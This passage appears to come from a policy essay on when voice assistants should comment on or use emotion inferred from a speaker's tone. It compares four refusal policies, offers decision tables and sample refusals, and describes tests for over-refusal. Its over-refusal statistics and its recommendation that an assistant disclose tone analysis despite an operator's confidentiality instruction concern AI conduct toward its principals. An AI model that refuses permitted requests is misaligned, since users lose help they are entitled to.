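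A company could therefore refuse to infer emotions from the voice and still comply with all three laws. But checking users' words for signs of suicide risk also intrudes on their privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that operators may have to monitor conversations and might keep sensitive information about users' mental health. China's rules also require providers to keep logs, so a company may have to keep a record of a conversation about suicide even if it does not want to.

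## Where should a refusal policy draw the line?

An assistant could refuse all comment on emotion, comment freely as long as it hedges, follow different rules in different settings, or decide by the kind of statement and what happens to it afterwards. The last option fits the evidence best, but it is also the most complicated to write and to test. The four policies give different results in these cases:

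1. A user rehearsing a speech asks, "Do I sound nervous?"
2. A user plays a recording and asks, "Is my partner lying?"
3. An operator's hidden instruction tells the assistant to score callers' anger.
4. A user says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice.
5. An employer uses the assistant to interview job applicants.
6. A user asks the assistant never to comment on tone of voice.

### Refuse all comment on emotion

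The EU's data protection authorities came close to this policy when they asked for a ban on most emotion inference in every setting. Wang and colleagues, whose HearSay benchmark tested which personal questions models refuse, suggest removing clues to a speaker's identity inside the audio encoder. Removing clues to emotion in the same way would be stronger than training a model to decline, because the language model would have no information about tone to act on.

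The best argument for refusing all emotion inference is that people express the same emotion too differently for any general rule to recognise it fairly. An essay on the Los Angeles Review of Books blog draws on interviews with Americans about anger online. Some voiced anger at injustice, some trolled and others kept quiet. The writers ask which of these an emotion-reading device from Amazon would count as anger. A complete refusal avoids that question, and compliance is easy to check because any remark about emotion breaks the rule.

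The refusal policy works worst when a user practicing a speech asks, "Do I sound nervous?" The user wants to know how an audience will hear the speech, and current software is best at predicting listeners' impressions.

Ignoring tone can also spoil tasks in which nobody mentions emotion. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Hear2Act* with 480 simulated service requests. In one, the user asks for a cheap flight but doesn't mention three other needs, such as travelling by day. When the assistant suggests a night flight, the user says only "That could work...", in a hesitant voice. Five text models ended with the best option 27% of the time when given only transcripts, and 64% of the time when the researchers added a correct note on whether the user was still unsatisfied. The note added only 6 percentage points when the user put the objection into words.

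An assistant can get part of this benefit without listening to tone. On 48 of the scenarios, the models succeeded 35% of the time with no notes, 68% with correct notes, and 53% when every note marked the user as unsatisfied. Treating every acceptance as provisional therefore achieved more than half of the gain from correct notes. An assistant that refused to use tone could still ask, "Does that time suit you?"

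### Permit all comment with a hedge

GPT-4o's hedged answers about accents are an example for this policy to follow. In *ParaBridge*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) argue that a competent assistant should answer a frightened speaker differently from a calm one, though they do not propose a rule about hedging. In safety tests, a short reminder to pay attention to the voice raised how often Qwen3-Omni took account of vocal cues from 15% to 29%. They then trained the model to behave as though it had received the reminder, which raised the figure to 40%.

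This policy treats tone as part of what the user is communicating, and the hedge leaves room for the user to correct a mistake. It fails badly when someone asks whether their partner is lying, because the voice gives no reliable basis for even a hedged answer like "Your partner may be lying." The hedge also gives callers little protection when an operator stores their anger scores and sorts them by score.

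The effects of permissive training can also spread further than a developer intends. Wang, Ni and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 examples in which a child was speaking or audible in the background. None of the examples was about emotion, but the model's rate of responding to emotional voices rose from zero to 56%. A developer that taught an assistant to be careful around children might also make it more responsive to adults' moods.

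### Decide by setting

The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work and in education is the clearest example of a policy based on setting. The best argument for it is that employers have power over workers, and schools over students, which would remain true even if the software became accurate. The rule is also practical for a company that sells to schools, because the company knows where people will use its product even if it cannot predict what they will ask.

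Secret scoring of callers' anger is the hardest case for this approach. The EU ban does not protect customers, even those who depend heavily on the company. Keeping the analysis secret is unlawful because companies must tell callers about it, but that duty does not prohibit the scoring itself.

A general-purpose assistant also has trouble identifying the setting. Someone rehearsing for a job interview at home can sound just like someone in a real interview. Knowing the setting also doesn't help when a user asks the assistant never to comment on tone, because that request is as reasonable at home as it is at work.

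### Decide by the kind of statement and its use

Liu and colleagues come close to this policy in their discussion of ethics. They think an assistant that hears hesitation in a user's voice should ask for clarification, and should not use the hesitation to infer sensitive attributes, overrule what the user has said or make a high-stakes decision without confirmation. The European Commission follows similar reasoning when it lets employees use emotion recognition for their own training, provided the personnel department never sees the results.

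The main advantage is that the strictest limits apply where the evidence is weakest or a mistake is hardest to undo. The first table covers who wants the statement.

| Inference from the voice | A user asks about themselves | A user asks about another person | An operator asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description ("speaking quietly") | Answer, because the user can check it against the recording | Answer, because anyone with the recording can check it | Allow if the service needs it, because a call cannot run smoothly without cues such as pauses |
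| Impression ("sounds sad") | Answer with a hedge, because the user wants to know how others will hear them | Offer several interpretations, because the other person is not there to correct a mistake | Allow only for adjusting replies, and tell callers, because the operator's interests may conflict with theirs |
| Attribution ("is sad") | Help the user reflect but do not assert it, because the user has better evidence | Refuse and suggest asking, because the other person knows more than the recording shows | Refuse, except in medical care the speaker has agreed to, because a caller's voice rarely establishes a feeling |
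| Concealment claim ("is hiding it") | Refuse, because it contradicts the user without independent evidence | Refuse, because the voice has no reliable sign of lying and an accusation can ruin a relationship | Refuse, because most flags would be wrong and callers might never learn of them |

The second table considers what happens to the statement.

| Inference from the voice | Reply in the moment | Stored record | Decision about someone |
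|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Allow, because the user can correct a mistake at once | Allow for a purpose the speaker chose, such as speech practice, because others could later use the data to infer mood | Allow only if the sound itself matters, such as whether an announcement is audible, because illness and accent affect it too |
| Impression | Allow if the user asks; otherwise prefer an open question, because even a hedged remark can influence people | Allow only if the speaker wants it and can delete it, because later readers may mistake it for a fact | Refuse, because the decision would reproduce listeners' biases |
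| Attribution | Rely on what the user has said, because the voice alone is weak evidence | Keep only the speaker's own reports, because nobody can check an inferred feeling months later | Refuse, except where a clinician checks the result with the patient's agreement, because a wrong label could cost someone a job or a loan |
| Concealment claim | Refuse, because an open question can learn more without accusing anyone | Refuse, because the entry could make others doubt everything the speaker says | Refuse, because people can hardly prove that they were not hiding a feeling |

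A use is allowed only if both tables permit it. For example, when a user asks "do I sound nervous?", the assistant may answer, but the operator may not keep the answer unless the user wants a record. The tables cover only inference from the voice, so if a user says "I'm miserable", the assistant can respond to the words. It can also respond unprompted when someone is unmistakably sobbing.

Results from Hear2Act suggest that an assistant often does not need to name an emotion. The researchers gave two audio models the transcript plus a written emotion label from existing software, and the models succeeded in 29% to 33% of the tasks, depending on the software. When the models instead wrote down whether the user seemed satisfied with the recommendation, they succeeded in 40%. The benchmark favours that narrower question because Liu and colleagues built it around hidden objections. The voices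 were also synthetic. Still, for booking a flight, it is more useful to know whether the user is satisfied than whether they are anxious, and it reveals less about them.

The hardest case for this policy is a user who says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice. An assistant might avoid saying "you are upset" but still ask "what's upsetting you?", which assumes the same thing. A developer therefore needs rules for what a reply assumes as well as what it states.

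### AURAL's line between sound and speaker

Wang and colleagues already tried to draw a similar line when they developed the AURAL speech model. They acknowledge in their ethics statement that inferring emotion from a voice can turn into profiling. They therefore limited the written reasoning in AURAL's training data to impressions of the sound that affect the reply, and left out inferences about the speaker's stable personality, illness and social status. The reasoning may mention apparent age, gender or accent only when this matters to the answer, as when a child's voice calls for simpler words.

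This is a sensible starting point. It would stop an interviewer's assistant from inferring from a quiet voice that a candidate lacks confidence, or a mood app from inferring that a user is depressed. It also gives the developer a reason to discard details that do not help the user.

The line is less protective for hidden emotions. The researchers selected recordings in which the speaker had not put the feeling into words. Each conversational training example lists an audible cue, the need it suggests, a plan for the reply, and sometimes a risk to avoid. Inferring the need from the cue can easily become attributing a feeling to the speaker.

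In one published example, a speaker announces a promotion in a low, slow voice with a heavy sigh. The reasoning given is that the speaker is reluctant and overwhelmed. The reply says that, from their tone, "it feels more like a heavy weight than a celebration", and asks what is weighing on them most. Someone who was delighted but out of breath from climbing stairs would find this baffling. Asking "How do you feel about the new role?" would suit a speaker who was overwhelmed as well as one who was only out of breath.

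In a better example, a speaker says in a tense voice that they have nothing to say to anybody. The assistant infers defensive anger in its reasoning but doesn't mention it in its reply: "Understood. I will step back and leave you be." This would still be a good answer if the speaker were tired and not angry. That suggests a practical rule for unprompted replies: an assistant may let the voice influence its reply as long as the reply would be appropriate even if the inference were wrong.

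AURAL's restriction applies to single replies, so it also needs a limit on storage. Although a remark that a user sounds flat concerns only one moment, ninety such remarks in a file could support a conclusion about illness or personality, a kind of conclusion the ethics statement excludes.

Auditors would also have trouble checking whether the finished model stays within the line. AURAL replaces most written reasoning with internal numerical states, which cuts the delay before its answer from 1.22 seconds to 0.10. Its training keeps those states partly translatable into words, but they are harder to inspect than a written note. In Hear2Act, a model writes down its conclusion before acting, which makes it easier to audit. A developer could restrict the note to a short list of permitted entries, such as "settled" and "not settled", but would then have to delete the notes as well.

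### The six cases compared

| Case | Refuse all | Permit with a hedge | Decide by setting | Decide by statement and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do I sound nervous?" | Refuses | Answers | Answers at home; at work, answers only if the employer cannot see the result | Answers with an impression |
| "Is my partner lying?" | Refuses | Gives a hedged guess | Answers, since this is private life | Refuses, and helps in another way |
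| Hidden anger scores | Refuses | Supplies scores with a confidence level | Refuses for staff; allows for customers who have been told | Refuses to score callers, but may respond to frustration |
| Shaking "I'm fine" | Responds to the words only | "You sound upset" | Depends on where the user is | Offers a choice or asks an open question |
| Job interview | Refuses to assess emotion | Reports "possible nervousness" | Refuses | Refuses to assess emotion, but helps applicants rehearse |
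| "Never comment on my tone" | Already complies | Complies as a matter of style | Setting gives no answer | Complies, and lets the user stop other uses of tone |

The AI would refuse in the partner, anger-score and interview cases whether it refused all comment or decided by statement and use. The main difference is that refusing all comment also denies help to people who ask about themselves. Hedging serves those people well but gives no protection when somebody else receives the result.

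The hidden instruction raises a question about authority as well as accuracy. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults that people can change. For instance, a user can set aside the default against abuse by asking for a comic insult. OpenAI recognises in the Model Spec that no set of defaults suits every user and context. Under the policy proposed here, the bans on claiming that a user is concealing an emotion and on keeping secret emotion scores would be fixed rules. Hedging would be a default, so a user could ask for a blunt opinion of their speech.

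Operators should not be able to override a user's request that the assistant never comment on their tone. Otherwise, an operator could instruct the assistant to "show empathy by naming the caller's mood" and the user would have no way to stop it. The assistant should also do more than stop commenting, because the user may also object to a consoling voice or a mood score in a file, and may not know that these are separate from comments. The most dependable response is a "words only" mode in which the language model receives a transcript and no audio. A separate component could still detect when the user has stopped talking.

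### Refusals that still help

Language models tend to refuse bluntly. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how they word their refusals, found that 90% of refusals were explicit, only 3% began with an explanation, and none were softened with a hedge. Citing earlier research, it notes that people usually apologise, explain or suggest an alternative when they refuse.

Being explicit is useful when the user asks for something impossible. "I'm not sure I can tell whether he's lying" could suggest that the assistant has noticed something. A better reply to the question about a partner would be:

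> "I can't tell from a voice whether someone is lying, and I don't know of any app that can do it reliably. People hesitate or sound tense for many reasons. If you tell me what's worrying you, I can help you work out what you could check, or how to bring it up."

The user gets an answer about the technology, a reason to distrust other lie detectors and some help with the underlying problem. The assistant should not add that the partner sounds tense unless the user asks what is audible, because a user who has just asked about lying may take "tense" to mean "guilty".

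When a user who is rearranging appointments says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice, an announcement that the assistant does not infer emotions would be absurd. It can decline to name a feeling without mentioning that it has declined:

> "Okay. Tuesday's meeting is now on Thursday. We can do the rest now or leave it for later."

This works whether the user is frightened, is cold or always sounds that way. The last question gives a distressed user a chance to talk, and the others can ignore it.

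For an employer who asks which applicant sounded most enthusiastic, the assistant could reply:

> "I don't rate applicants' emotions, because nerves, an accent or a cold can change how someone sounds. I can compare what each person said with the job requirements and show you the passages I used."

That reply should describe what the system does. If the model received the audio, tone could still affect how it compares the answers, so the employer should give it transcripts with the names removed.

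### Consent, notice, storage and control

Consent has to come from the person whose voice the system analyses. A user can agree to analysis of their own speech, but not on behalf of a partner in a recording. The people recorded in AURAL's training data had not agreed to this use, and its developers treat that as a reason to limit what they release.

Consent also means little if users are penalized for refusing, so they should be able to decline the analysis and keep the rest of the service. That may not be enough at work, where employees may worry about what a refusal suggests. Managers should therefore not receive employees' emotion scores, even with consent.

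Operators should tell people how the system will use what it infers from their voice. A useful notice would be "We estimate frustration from your voice and use it to decide who answers your call. Say 'no analysis' to turn this off." A caller who heard only "We may analyse your call to improve our service" would not learn that anger affects their place in the queue. If a user asks the assistant whether it is analysing their tone, it should answer truthfully, even if the operator has told it to keep this confidential.

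How long a system keeps voice data should depend on why it needs the data. An assistant that slows down for a hesitant user needs its estimate for a few seconds and can discard it after the reply. A speech coach may need recordings for as long as the user wants to compare them. In both cases, the limit has to cover the audio and anything the system derives from it, including a profile of how the user normally sounds.

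Users need separate controls for whether the AI comments on their emotions, adapts to them, or stores impressions of them, because people may want one without the others. Someone might welcome a slower reply but hate being told that they sound stressed. A reasonable default would be for the AI to make no unprompted comments on emotion, adapt only its pace and clarity, and store no impressions. A user who wants a mood diary could turn on storage and correct or delete entries. An operator could make these settings stricter but not looser.

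### How to test whether an assistant complies

A developer should begin with one set of spoken requests that the policy forbids, such as asking whether a partner is lying, and another set that sounds similar but is permitted, such as asking whether a rehearsed apology sounds sincere. The refusal rate on the first set shows how well the assistant follows the ban, and the rate on the second shows how often it over-refuses.

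Yang and colleagues, who measured over-refusal in audio models, combine the two figures in one score:

score = 2 × R × (1 − O) ÷ [R + (1 − O)]

Here R is the share of forbidden requests that the assistant refuses, and O is the share of permitted requests that it refuses. An assistant that refuses every request scores 0, as does one that refuses none. Suppose assistant A refuses 95% of forbidden requests and 40% of permitted ones, while assistant B refuses 85% of forbidden requests and 10% of permitted ones. A scores 0.74 and B scores 0.87. But B grants three times as many forbidden requests as A, which matters a great deal if granting them means accusing someone of lying. Developers should therefore publish both rates for each cell of the decision tables.

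Detecting rare failures requires large tests. If an assistant never claims that a user is hiding an emotion in 300 attempts to provoke such a claim, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service that received a million similar questions could make about 10,000 such claims.

The developer should also compare refusal rates across groups of speakers. Qwen3-Omni refused 50% of Yang and colleagues' harmless requests in a male voice and 42% in a female one, although the words and background were the same. Emotion in the request can have a similar effect. *EmoRSS* (2026), which tries to reduce over-refusal triggered by emotional expression, pairs ordinary requests with emotional versions. It measures both the model's leaning towards refusal before the first word of the reply and whether the full reply refuses. Developers of voice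 assistants should make the same comparison, because a policy meant to protect upset users could make the assistant less willing to help them.

#### Changing only the tone

Refusal rates don't measure whether a model silently uses tone, so a developer also needs the test described earlier, with the same words in different voices. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) provides a useful design. Its researchers took ambiguous sentences, produced each in two contrasting emotions, and asked a model to write a fitting reply to each version that strongly reflected the emotion without naming it. Such pairs could help testers recognise silent adaptation, which a search for words like "sad" would miss.

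The policy proposed here allows some differences between the replies but not others, so the tester has to decide which are acceptable before the test. Suppose 100 callers ask for a refund in a calm voice and 100 use the same words in an angry one. The policy allows the assistant to speak more slowly to the angry callers. But if it offers a refund to 12 of the calm callers and 30 of the angry ones, it has based a decision on tone and put the calm callers at a disadvantage.

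A model sometimes appears to react to a voice when it would give the same answer without one. HearSay also asked its questions with empty audio to learn which answers a model tends to give when it has heard nothing. If an assistant replies "a little nervous" to silence as often as to speech, its answer to "do I sound nervous?" is worthless, even if hedged. Testers should repeat all these checks after each update because Wang, Ni and colleagues found that training on one vocal cue can change how a model responds to another.

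To check storage, an auditor would have to trace test calls through the operator's systems and confirm that no mood score appears in customer files and that deleted recordings are gone from backups after the stated period.

### Do hedged impressions still mislead?

Critics can object that users will ignore the hedge. In a survey of 188 people, *On Being Told How We Feel* found strong interest in automatically tracking stress and emotion, and many respondents expected such systems to measure their feelings objectively. Someone who expects this may treat "you might sound tense" as a cautious reading from an accurate instrument.

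This objection rules out hedging as a complete policy. It is why an assistant should ask open questions rather than volunteer impressions, and why impressions should stay out of records and decisions. The objection is weaker when a user asks how they sound, because the answer is about how an audience might hear them, and they can seek other opinions. Wording may also help. If the assistant says "Some listeners might hear nerves, others might just think you're speaking fast," the user can tell that it is predicting listeners' judgments, whereas "you may be nervous" only adds doubt to a claim about the user's feelings.

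Researchers don't yet know whether better wording reduces an impression's influence on how users say they feel, but they could find out fairly easily. After people talk to an assistant, it could randomly give each of them a plain impression of their emotions, a hedged one, an open question or no comment, and then ask how they feel. If the hedged impression shifted people's answers as much as the plain one, assistants should give impressions only on request and point out features of the sound that users can check for themselves.

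### What if users go to another tool?

If an assistant refuses to judge from a recording whether a user's partner is being honest, the user can upload the recording to an app that offers to do it. In that case the refusal doesn't protect the partner, and the user may get a worse answer from a less careful company.

But the other app cannot supply reliable evidence either, because the voice does not contain it. A refusal deprives the user only of a guess, and it at least spares the partner an accusation backed by an assistant the user may trust for everything else. The explanation matters more than the refusal, because a user who has learned why voice lie detection fails is better prepared for the app's confident result. A bare "I can't help with that" might suggest that the assistant could tell but is not allowed to.

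The objection is much stronger when the request is harmless. Refusing to tell someone whether a speech sounds nervous protects nobody, and that person will probably turn to another tool, which may keep the recording or present its guess as a fact.

If a developer refuses to provide secret anger scores, a call centre that wants them may buy them elsewhere, and stopping that is a matter for the law. But the refusal still means that the assistant the call centre already uses does not include the scoring, so the call centre has to choose and pay for a separate product.
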